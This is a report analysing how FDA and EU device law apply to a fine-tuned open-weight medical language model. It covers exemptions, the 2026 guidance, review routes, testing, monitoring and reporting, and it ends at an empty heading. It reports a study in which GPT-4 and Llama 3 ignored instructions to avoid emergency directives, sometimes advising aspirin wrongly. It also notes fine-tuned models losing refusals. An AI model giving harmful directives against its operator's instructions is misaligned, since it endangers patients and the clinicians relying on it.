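Developers often post the weights of medical models with a notice that they are for research, not clinical use. Under US law, that notice is one piece of evidence among others about the model's intended use. Some commenters wanted FDA to consider only promotional claims. FDA replied in the Federal Register's *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021) that a firm could then escape regulation by making no claims or by making false ones.

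The court cases the FDA cited include sellers of cheap alternatives to Viagra and Botox who used labels such as "for research only", and sellers of synthetic marijuana marked "not for human consumption". In another case, people sold unlabelled balloons of laughing gas in the car park of a rock concert, and the court thought the lack of labels might strengthen the evidence of intent. The case of a device called the Toftness Radiation Detector is a closer comparison, because the court relied partly on testimony that people had treated patients with the device, along with the seller's training programme and financial arrangements.

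FDA takes a similar approach to laboratory tests sold for research use only. Mondaq's *What to Watch Potential Increase in Enforcement of RUO Diagnostics* describes a warning letter about a test whose buyers had signed certifications that they would use it only for research. FDA still concluded that the test was for clinical use. Making medical claims and selling to clinical organisations that do no research both count heavily against a seller.

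All of these cases involve drugs or physical products, so applying them to model weights is an inference, though a fairly safe one in extreme cases. FDA has little to object to when a university posts a fine-tune alongside a paper, with a research notice and no clinical customers. The same notice does not help a company that sells the model to clinics and trains their doctors to use it.

The hard case is a developer that posts weights for research only and then learns that hospitals are using them on patients. The developer can learn very little from a rising download count, but an email from a hospital pharmacist about a dosing error makes the clinical use clear. This knowledge can show that the developer intends a medical use, but doesn't automatically do so. A developer that replies by repeating the research-only restriction and declining to help is in a much better position than one that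 offers a fix. Whoever ignored the restriction and put the model into a clinic has given it a medical purpose of their own.

Google's MedGemma is a different case because Google names clinical decision support among its possible uses and leaves validation to developers. The definition of a device includes components, so someone could argue that it already covers weights published for building clinical products. FDA would probably find it easier to pursue whoever sells the finished product and controls the claims about it.

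### The exemption for software that advises clinicians

Use A is plainly about diagnosis and treatment, so the model is a device unless an exemption applies. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some clinical decision support out of the device definition. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. **Inputs:** it doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from other measuring equipment.
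2. **Medical information:** its purpose is to display, analyse or print information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines and published studies.
3. **Recommendations:** it supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. **Independent review:** it enables that professional to check the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't primarily rely on it.

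FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance (2026) explains how the agency reads these criteria. A model that accepts only text has a good chance of meeting the criterion on inputs. A doctor may type in a potassium result or paste in a radiologist's written report. But FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern, even when they are just numbers in the patient's record, and its examples of devices include software that analyses hourly oxygen readings. Photographs also count as medical images if the software analyses them for a medical purpose, whatever the reason someone took them. If the base model can read images, the company should switch that off and have the software reject pasted monitor data.

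The doctor's description of the patient meets the medical information criterion, but what the model adds from its training may not. FDA expects sources other than patient information to be verified, reliable and supported by evidence. In one of its examples, software that turns a radiologist's findings into a report with a recommended diagnosis stays under FDA oversight if nobody can trace the information behind the diagnosis to well-understood and accepted sources. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, attributed that result to the medical information criterion in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. A strict reading could keep any language model that answers from memory under FDA oversight, because developers rarely disclose the training text. None of FDA's examples involves a language model, so the company can't be sure that FDA would apply the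 criterion this way.

The recommendations criterion is easier to meet because the users are doctors. FDA accepts a list of options, a ranked list or a set of next steps. It does not accept a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, or software that replaces the doctor's judgment. A chat model may produce acceptable or unacceptable output, depending on how the doctor words the question.

### Why a language model's basis is hard to check

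To allow independent review, FDA recommends that the developer state who should use the software, for which patients, and what information the software needs. The developer should also describe in plain language how it built and validated the algorithm, including the data it used and the clinical results. Each answer should include the relevant facts about the patient and note anything missing.

One of FDA's examples closely resembles the company's model. The software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. FDA classes it as a device because doctors can't tell which information it takes from the record, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation. The company can describe its own 100,000 examples, but it has never seen the 15 trillion tokens the base developer trained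 on.

Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, gives three reasons why language models fail this criterion:

- The real basis of an answer is a series of probabilities over tokens, which no clinician can inspect. If the doctor asks the model to explain itself, the explanation is just more generated text.
- A citation may be invented, or it may be a real source that doesn't support the claim.
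- A confident single answer hides how uncertain the model was.

The objection about probabilities rests on a stricter standard than FDA's. FDA is willing to accept a summary of the approach for AI techniques, and a doctor can check a dose against the drug's label without following the arithmetic. The problem with citations is much more serious. In a scenario Xu invented, a doctor asks about apixaban, a blood thinner, for an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.7 mg/dL. The label calls for the lower dose of 2.5 mg twice daily if the patient meets at least two of three conditions: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets all three, but the model recommends 5 mg and supports it with guideline text that doesn't exist.

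If the software had fetched the label and displayed the passage beside the answer, the doctor could have caught the error in seconds. Showing the source this way is probably the company's best route to the exemption. In a matching FDA example, software that lists treatments for kidney failure stays outside the device definition because it identifies the guidelines it uses, explains how the patient fits their criteria and flags missing information. A fine-tuned model that answers from its parameters alone does none of this. Even with retrieval, the company would need to watch doctors using the software, because doctors can't review much if they don't have time to open the links.

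### What changed in January 2026

In its previous guidance, from 2022, FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022), several types of software that qualified under a 2019 draft no longer qualified. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote.

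FDA issued the replacement on 6 January 2026. The commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They found it unusual that FDA had not asked for public comment first.

| Topic | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Makes the software a device | Still makes it a device, but FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
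| Risk score | A score for a specific disease makes the software a device | FDA won't enforce the rules for some scores, such as future cardiovascular risk, but will for risk in the next 24 hours |
| Time-critical advice | Fails the recommendations criterion | Fails the independent review criterion, because the doctor has no time to check |
| Automation bias (people's tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion) | A reason to doubt that urgent or highly automated output is only a recommendation | A reason to doubt that the doctor can review it independently |

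The change on time-critical advice does not let emergency software qualify as non-device software, though some readers thought it did. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains this, and in FDA's examples, software that detects stroke or sepsis and alerts a doctor is still a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. That seems right for emergencies, but the policy on single recommendations meaningfully loosens the rules.

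The new policy even covers something close to use A. FDA says it won't enforce the rules against software that recommends one approved antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The maker of such a tool can work out in advance when only one drug is appropriate, but the company can't do that for every question a doctor might type into its model. The National Law Review also points out that FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option was appropriate. The company would do better to train the model to give a ranked list with reasons, which meets the recommendations criterion without relying on the new policy.

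This matters because enforcement discretion is weaker than an exemption. Software that Congress exempted is not a device and is outside FDA's authority, while software under enforcement discretion remains a device that FDA has chosen to leave alone for now. The guidance doesn't bind FDA or anyone else, and the agency can revise it quickly. It reissued the January text on January 29, 23 days after the first version, to remove leftover wording about time-critical decisions. The policy also doesn't excuse a failure on any other criterion, so it doesn't help a model if a doctor can't check the basis for its recommendations. Nor does it prevent an injured patient from suing.

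### Whether instructions can keep a model inside the exemption

The company might hope to qualify by instructing the model to offer options and never directives. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this on 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that FDA had not authorised it, and that it must not give specific directives, especially in emergencies. They asked for advice on preventive care, then on an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose), and then added a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, then repeated everything with 48 examples from FDA's 2022 guidance added to the instructions.

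The table gives the share of answers that FDA's criteria would class as device-like, meaning a specific diagnosis or treatment in an emergency.

| Request | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency with the intern's plea, basic instructions | 80% | 36% |
| Emergency with the intern's plea, 48 examples added | 68% | 76% |

The preventive care row counts final answers. In four answers, Llama 3 first gave device-like advice, then replaced it with a refusal. Adding the examples did not change the overall rates for emergencies.

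Each percentage for emergencies is based on 25 answers, so small differences mean little. The 52 percent for Llama 3 is 13 answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33 to 70 percent. The study doesn't show that either model was a device, because the law depends on intended use and Weissman and colleagues measured output. But it is good evidence that instructions alone won't keep a model within the exemption. For use A, the company would need a separate check that recognises emergencies and sends the doctor to the clinic's standard protocol.

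### Opening the model to patients

The exemption does not apply in use B because it covers only recommendations to health care professionals. FDA states that software advising patients or caregivers does "meet the definition of a device". Showing a source for every answer would not change that, because the reader is not a professional. FDA says it will apply its existing policies to such software, and under some of them it chooses not to enforce the rules.

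The most tempting of these is FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which the agency also revised on 6 January. It covers low-risk products whose only purpose is general wellness, such as managing weight, sleep or stress. A product may mention a chronic disease only in a limited way, for example by promoting exercise that may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the main change concerns non-invasive wearables that estimate measurements like blood pressure or blood glucose.

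A clinic's question-answering model does not fit FDA's wellness category. FDA takes a product out of that category if its labelling, interface or functionality includes references to specific diseases or guidance on treatment. A wellness product may suggest seeing a professional, but it can't name a condition or call a reading abnormal. The model would probably break these limits the first time a patient asked about chest pain, and the Weissman study suggests that telling it to discuss only wellness would not reliably prevent this.

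### Why general chatbots escape, and whether they should

ChatGPT and its rivals answer questions about chest pain every day without FDA clearance. Weissman and colleagues attribute this to the disclaimer on most of these models that they are not for medical advice. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload their health records, and said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

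There is a reasonable case for leaving these products alone. People have long looked up symptoms in books and search engines, and a general chatbot has no particular medical purpose. FDA authorises a device for a specific use, which makes little sense for software that will discuss anything, and Weissman and colleagues suggest that such models may need a new kind of authorisation. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper relevant to the review of such products. Much of the device-like advice in Weissman and colleagues' study was what any bystander should hear, such as to call an ambulance or give naloxone for an opioid overdose. Strict enforcement could therefore make chatbots more dangerous if they withheld such advice to avoid being regulated as devices.

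Weissman and colleagues judged all of the models' suggestions clinically appropriate, which would strengthen this case, but their results cast doubt on that judgment. Llama 3's advice for stroke, anaphylaxis and opioid overdose included giving aspirin. Aspirin does nothing for an overdose, and it can make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding, which a bystander cannot tell.

The argument that health chatbots are medical devices starts from the same regulation that makes a "research only" label ineffective. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), two students argue that OpenAI knows its users ask for medical advice, and that a single device function is enough to bring a product under FDA regulation. They also treat the lack of safeguards against self-diagnosis as a design choice that shows intent. That last argument goes too far, since it would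 also make any search engine that accepts symptoms a device. Their stronger argument is that ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to the user's records, which a medical website does not do.

There is also evidence of risk. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, ranked misuse of AI chatbots first among its health technology hazards for 2026. The trial by Bean and colleagues gives some support to both sides, since people using chatbots were neither better nor clearly worse at deciding what to do than people using their usual sources.

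On balance, the general chatbots have a defensible position under current law, and the health versions have a much weaker one. States have begun to act against chatbots under their own laws, whatever FDA decides. The general chatbots' position doesn't help the clinic network much, because its model has medical training and a health care provider offers it to its own patients. A disclaimer that the model gives no medical advice would contradict the product's purpose.

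The network could still offer patients a more limited tool without FDA review. Congress also exempted software for the administrative support of a health care facility, so the model could book appointments and explain how to prepare paperwork, while questions about symptoms would go to a nurse.

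## Getting a fine-tuned model through FDA review

If the clinics' model discusses symptoms and treatment and no exemption covers it, the company needs FDA's permission before selling it. FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and the class largely determines how much a maker has to prove.

### Three routes to market

The usual route for moderate-risk software is the 510(k), named after a section of the device statute. The maker picks a device already lawfully on the market, called the predicate, and shows that the new one is substantially equivalent to it. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. The maker doesn't have to prove from scratch that the product helps patients.

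A new kind of device has no predicate and falls into Class III by default. Its maker can use the De Novo route to ask FDA for a lower class. To succeed, the maker must show that the risks are low or moderate and that FDA's general rules, plus any special ones it writes for that type of device, can control them. If FDA agrees, later makers can use the device as a predicate.

Class III devices go through premarket approval, which requires the maker to give FDA direct evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

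A model that answers any clinical question has no obvious predicate, so a 510(k) is a poor fit for either use as the clinics imagine it. If use A lost its exemption, perhaps because the model answers from memory without showing sources, the company could narrow the model to one task, such as choosing antibiotics for adult urinary infections. The narrower tool might have a predicate, and if not, it would be a reasonable De Novo candidate. Use B is harder because a missed heart attack can kill, and FDA might require premarket approval for software that tells the public whether chest pain can wait.

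### What FDA cleared in UpDoc

The closest thing to a cleared patient chatbot is UpDoc, a prescription-only insulin app for adults with type 2 diabetes. FDA (2025) cleared it through a 510(k) on 23 December, 85 days after receiving the application. The predicate was d-Nav, an older app that calculates insulin doses. The app works in four steps:

1. A health care provider enters a plan for the patient: the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, how to adjust them, the blood glucose target, and what to do about particular symptoms.
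2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms, using a keypad, text chat or voice.
3. The software calculates the next dose from those reports and the provider's rules.
4. The app gives the patient the new dose or, where the plan calls for it, an instruction to eat something sweet, contact the provider or get medical help.

By default an adjustment can't exceed 20 percent, so the next instruction for someone on 20 units would fall between 16 and 24. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

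FDA's letter and summaries do not contain the terms "language model" or "generative AI". The claim that the device uses language models comes from UpDoc, which announced in June 2026 that it had the first cleared software device with patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps firms through FDA review, compares FDA's records with UpDoc's patents. One patent describes giving a language model an agenda and a set of blanks to fill in, while a clinical algorithm contains the dosing logic. The language model therefore seems to collect the data, and fixed rules set the dose.

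UpDoc submitted no clinical testing. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists studies in which patients and providers tried the critical tasks, along with software documentation and a risk analysis. Having rules set the dose guards against most of the danger but not all of it. If the software recorded a spoken glucose reading of 60 as 160, the rules could raise the dose of someone whose blood sugar was already too low. FDA's published records give no error rate for that step.

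The clearance seems to contradict a health department spokesperson, who told the trade news site MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI device yet. The definition of a generative AI device probably explains the difference. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA means devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. UpDoc's patients can type their readings on a keypad, and no generated text affects the dose calculation. Alternatively, the spokesperson may have relied on FDA's records, which don't mention a language model.

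On either explanation, UpDoc is a weak precedent for the clinics' model, because that model writes the medical advice itself. But UpDoc suggests a workable design for a limited version of use B, in which the fine-tuned model talks to patients and rules written by clinicians determine what the patients should do.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

FDA published its first detailed thinking on generative AI devices on 18 August 2026, in a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper has no legal force. FDA's web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications. FDA also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

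Formal FDA policy could be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 but its main guidance documents only years later, making policy through individual decisions in the meantime. A company that applies now would negotiate with FDA, case by case, over what evidence to provide, and FDA's new discussion paper is the best available indication of what reviewers might ask for.

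FDA suggests judging the risk of each software function by how independently it acts and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The four levels of independence are information that doesn't direct anyone, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The consequences range from limited to severe. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares this approach to the standard method for device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. An error is more likely to reach the patient when a function has less supervision.

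Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes FDA's examples of where software falls on the grid. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy sits low. Advising someone whether chest pain needs an emergency department sits high, even though the software only provides information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

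Uses A and B each cover a range of positions on this grid, because the same model answers both trivial and dangerous questions. FDA's examples settle how to classify the patient questions in this table, and the doctor's questions are classified by analogy.

| Question | Independence | Consequence of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor asks for possible causes of a mild rash (use A) | Non-directive | Limited |
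| A doctor asks what dose of a blood thinner to prescribe (use A) | Action-directing | Severe, though the doctor can check |
| A patient asks what to put on poison ivy (use B) | Action-directing | Limited |
| A patient asks whether chest pain can wait (use B) | Action-directing | Severe |

Both uses stay below the action-taking levels while the model only writes text, but they would move up if the network connected the model to its prescribing system.

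Several of FDA's refinements make use B riskier. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an answer less directive. Patients may be less able than clinicians to spot a bad answer, so FDA is considering whether patient-facing functions carry more risk. FDA also wants to assess whole conversations, because a chat can start with general information and end with instructions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also raises the question of whether a function is riskier when a generalist uses it than when a specialist does. That question affects use A, and a clinic network that mostly employs family doctors should expect it.

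Companies can't yet work out from the grid what to submit because, as Covington notes, FDA hasn't said how much evidence each region requires or how the regions map onto Classes I to III. They may not map neatly. For example, FDA puts advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high on the grid, yet it cleared UpDoc in Class II without a clinical study, because a predicate existed and the rules were fixed.

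### Ten things to test

FDA's proposal for evidence borrows from the way medicine qualifies doctors. Nobody tests a doctor on every case they might meet. Doctors pass exams, practise under supervision, and face further checks later. A device that accepts any question can't go through exhaustive testing either, so FDA would sample its competence, starting with laboratory tests that it calls benchmarking. Innolitics lists the ten elements:

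| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How quickly the device escalates as a case worsens, and whether it escalates too little or too much |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and to drifting over a long chat, without refusing legitimate questions |
| Safety | Knowing its limits | False confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date |
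| Clinical | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, and no settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical | Communication | Clear and considerate language that doesn't encourage over-reliance |
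| Generalisability | Reliability | Consistent answers across repeated runs, rewording and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Differences by demographics, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agentic | Acting safely | Sound planning, noticing tool errors, and asking a human before irreversible steps |

A company would choose the elements that fit its device's purpose and risk. The agentic element would apply to the clinics' model only if the model could take actions.

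The clinics' model is most likely to have trouble with the safety elements, since fine-tuned models can stop refusing requests they should refuse and tend to become less safe as a conversation goes on. Adding a filter wouldn't easily fix this, because filters also block some ordinary clinical questions and FDA counts excessive refusal as a failure.

FDA wants companies to set their methods and passing scores before testing. It also wants graders, including any language model used as a grader, to be independent of both the applicant and the developer of the underlying model. On a strict reading, a company that built its product on Google's MedGemma could not use Google's Gemini to grade it.

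When a question has no single right answer, FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a median practising clinician. The company also needs to test the fine-tuned model against its own chat version, because a score against clinicians won't show which refusals the training removed.

Lenz raises a more basic problem. Engineers normally derive pass marks from a written specification of what the device should do, and FDA doesn't explain how to write one for software whose answers vary. This problem applies to a model that accepts any question, because "answers clinical questions accurately" is too vague to test and a list of every acceptable answer would be endless. Narrowing the product to one task would make the specification easier to write and improve the chances of finding a predicate.

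### Five ways to confirm it in the clinic

Benchmarks can't show how a device performs with real users and in real workflows, so FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five methods, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure:

1. Retrospective evaluation runs the device on real patient inputs from the past, with some synthetic cases where real data is scarce.
2. Shadow deployment runs it in a live clinic and records its outputs, but keeps them away from patient care.
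3. Standardised patient interactions use actors trained to present a particular case.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's work on real cases.
5. A prospective study follows actual use, sometimes as a randomised trial.

FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary for every device. For use A, the company could first test the model on old questions from the network's doctors, then run it on new ones for a few weeks without showing the doctors its answers. This shadow deployment would show how the model handles real questions, including badly worded ones, but not whether hurried doctors catch its mistakes.

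Shadow deployment has a different weakness in use B. The model would silently draft replies to messages that patients send to the network's nurses. Its first draft is a fair test, but the patient's next message responds to what the nurse wrote, not to the model's draft. The test therefore doesn't show how a conversation with the model would develop after the first turn, and safety tends to decline in later turns.

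Actors can hold a full conversation with the model, but they know which symptoms matter to the case, and the trial by Bean and colleagues showed that real patients often don't. For use B, only a prospective study with untrained people would measure the effect. The company should plan for one regardless of what FDA eventually requires.

### Trading certainty before sale for monitoring afterwards

The paper's most consequential idea is that FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it closely after launch. The maker could rerun the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

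Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to small companies, argues strongly for relying less on studies before launch and more on monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of people and can bankrupt a small company before its first sale, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. The argument is sound, though limited. FDA is already trying something similar. According to MedTech Dive, its TEMPO pilot lets companies collect real-world data without premarket authorisation, and one participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

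Monitoring works much less well for rare, severe errors. If a network's software gives ten dangerous answers to emergency messages in a year, and clinicians read a random 5 percent of conversations, the chance that they miss all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Reviewing every emergency conversation would fix that if the software could reliably recognise emergencies, but clinicians would still see each dangerous answer only after the patient had read it.

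Lenz adds that FDA has offered this kind of trade before, in guidance on premarket approval and De Novo applications, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Some of the monitoring ideas may also need new legal powers. It is too early for a small company to budget around the trade.

For use A, where a doctor reads every answer first, it seems reasonable to accept some uncertainty in return for monitoring. For use B, this seems reasonable only in the low part of the grid. The company should show that the model can handle emergencies before any patient relies on it.

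### How open weights change the review

FDA would evaluate the finished product as deployed, "and not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a large general model that others build on, such as Llama or Gemma. In the invented case, a good safety record for the base model therefore wouldn't carry over to the clinics' fine-tune, and the company would have to test the whole set-up the clinics will use, including any document search.

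The company needs some facts that only the base developer has. FDA warns that public benchmarks may be contaminated, meaning the questions were in the model's training data. The company can check its own 100,000 examples for overlap with a test set, but it can't check 15 trillion tokens of text that the base developer never released. Its safest option is to write new test questions or use clinic records that were never online.

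FDA's proposed remedy is a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The base developer would give FDA confidential information about its model, and a device maker could cite the file with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares it to an arrangement in drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can show FDA its recipe without showing the drug company. According to Innolitics, the file could include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, results for different patient groups, and a commitment to announce updates. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective.

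FDA recognises that developers have limited incentive to disclose. The incentive is weakest for open-weight models. The vendor of a hosted model earns money from every device built on it, so it may file to attract device makers. The base developer in the invented case gives its model away, may never have heard of the company, and might worry that a medical filing would look like evidence of medical intent. Google is more likely to file, since it publishes MedGemma specifically for health care developers. If the base developer never files, the company can still run any test it likes on the model's parameters, which a customer of a hosted model can't do.

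Open weights have a clearer advantage in stability. FDA asks how device makers should detect updates to a third party's model, and Innolitics has suggested rerunning a performance test every night. A company with its own copy can check in seconds whether the file's digital fingerprint matches the original's. It still has to control the rest of the system, since a new instruction or an updated document library can change the model's answers even when its weights stay the same.

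A frozen model also needs a different kind of monitoring. Rerunning last year's benchmark would mostly reproduce last year's score, but the model's knowledge goes out of date when guidelines change, so the company has to keep adding new questions. The company also needs a contract that gives it access to the logs, because the conversations stay on the network's own server.

### Retraining after clearance

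Sooner or later the company will want to retrain. FDA's clearance letter to UpDoc sets out the rule for 510(k) devices: the maker needs a new submission for a major change in intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Skipping a required submission makes the device "adulterated" and misbranded. The company must review and document smaller changes too. The rule would probably apply to the clinics' model like this:

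| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| New colours in the interface | Internal record only |
| Further training on 20,000 new question-answer pairs | New submission, unless FDA has approved a plan for it |
| Moving to a newer base model, such as MedGemma 2 | New submission and a full set of new tests |
| Opening a doctors' tool to patients | New submission, because the intended use changes |

The plan in the second row is a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes and the tests they must pass, FDA clears the plan along with the device, and changes that stay within it need no further submission. UpDoc's plan allows new insulins, languages and ways of entering data, but every change must keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic" and pass all automated tests. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly.

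A language model can't meet conditions like those, because retraining can shift any of its answers slightly. A plan for the clinics' model would need statistical limits. It might fix the number and type of new training examples, and require that the retrained model not exceed the cleared version's rate of unsafe answers in any category by more than a stated margin. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes plans of this kind, with statistical analysis and performance targets set in advance. It is unclear whether FDA would accept one for a model that writes free text.

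With an open-weight model, the network holds the parameters, so its engineers could retrain the model without asking the company. FDA's clearance would not cover the altered version, and the network would be acting as a device maker. The company should forbid retraining in its contract and check the model file's fingerprint at each service visit.

### How commenters divided

FDA took comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Business groups generally welcomed the approach but resisted anything resembling new obligations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a device needs, but not to assign its class or route to market. The Chamber also asks for objective criteria with worked examples. Without them, two makers could place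 similar devices differently, and sharp boundaries on the grid would tempt makers to design devices to suit the boundaries instead of addressing the risks.

The Chamber objects most directly to treating patient-facing tools as riskier by default. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medication today. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help much with use B, where patients will ask for medication advice whether or not the network wants them to. The Chamber also prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency", which could imply humanlike ability. It is right on this point, because a model that passed a general medical exam might still be poor at the specific task a clinic gives it.

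Doctors and patients have pushed harder on what happens after these devices are sold. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers held accountable for the devices' safety and performance. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still too loose and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots, even those not marketed for health.

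The same split appeared when FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices in general. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies wanted FDA to use its existing rules. The companies' position fits awkwardly with the proposed trade, because FDA can relax its demands before sale only if it can rely on monitoring afterwards, and it could not rely much on voluntary monitoring.

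### Reporting malfunctions and harm

Whatever happens to the discussion paper, Part 803 of FDA's device regulations already requires a manufacturer to report any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. Reports are normally due within 30 calendar days of learning of the event, or within five working days if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

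Hospitals and some outpatient facilities must also report deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. The regulation excludes physicians' offices, a category that may well include ordinary clinics in the network. The company should therefore require reports by contract, because it can't report events it doesn't know about. If use A stays within the exemption for clinical decision support, the model is not a device and none of these duties apply.

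FDA's reporting rules fit language models badly. They define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its specifications or perform as intended. If a company validated its model at 95 percent accuracy, it could argue that a wrong answer was one of the expected 5 percent and not a malfunction. In a December 2025 letter, the American Hospital Association asked FDA to update its reporting system for problems such as invented answers and declining performance ("model drift"). Until FDA does, the company should write its specification so that certain answers always count as malfunctions, such as a tenfold dosing error or advice to wait out a heart attack.

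The base developer probably has no duty to report, since it doesn't sell a device. The company doesn't have to warn the base developer or anyone else who fine-tuned the same model. Another hospital whose own fine-tune has the same flaw might learn of it only by searching FDA's public database of device reports.

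## Applying European medical device law

FDA clearance has no legal force in the European Union, so a company that wants to sell a device there must separately comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021. No central agency reviews products before sale. National authorities monitor the market, and the maker of a riskier product hires a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has designated to check devices. A device that meets the rules carries the CE mark, and its maker can sell it throughout the EU.

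### What the maker says the software is for

Under the MDR, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. The maker's label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation determine that purpose. The FDA also considers a product's design and what the seller knows about its customers, but neither appears in the European definition. A notice that model weights are for research only should therefore count for more in Europe, provided the developer's other statements don't contradict it. This doesn't help the company in the invented case, because it advertises to clinics.

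National authorities and the European Commission interpret the definition together in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025). It isn't legally binding, but the authorities that enforce the MDR helped to write it. Makers assess their own software against the definition, as the Finnish regulator Fimea points out. For a language model, most of the assessment comes down to whether the software:

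- does more with data than store, send or simply search it (a search tool that uses language processing for a medical purpose does more);
- acts for the benefit of individual patients, which software offering only scientific literature or generic treatment pathways does not.

A model that explained the guideline on blood thinners in general terms could fall outside the MDR, but it would be a device if the company intended doctors to enter a patient's age, weight and creatinine and receive a dose.

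Europe has no counterpart to the US exemption for decision support. The coordination group treats software as a device if it combines medical knowledge with a patient's data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment, whether the recommendation goes to a doctor or a patient. Showing the source beside each answer is the company's best way to stay outside FDA regulation. In Europe it is still good design, but it doesn't change the model's legal status.

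### Risk classes for uses A and B

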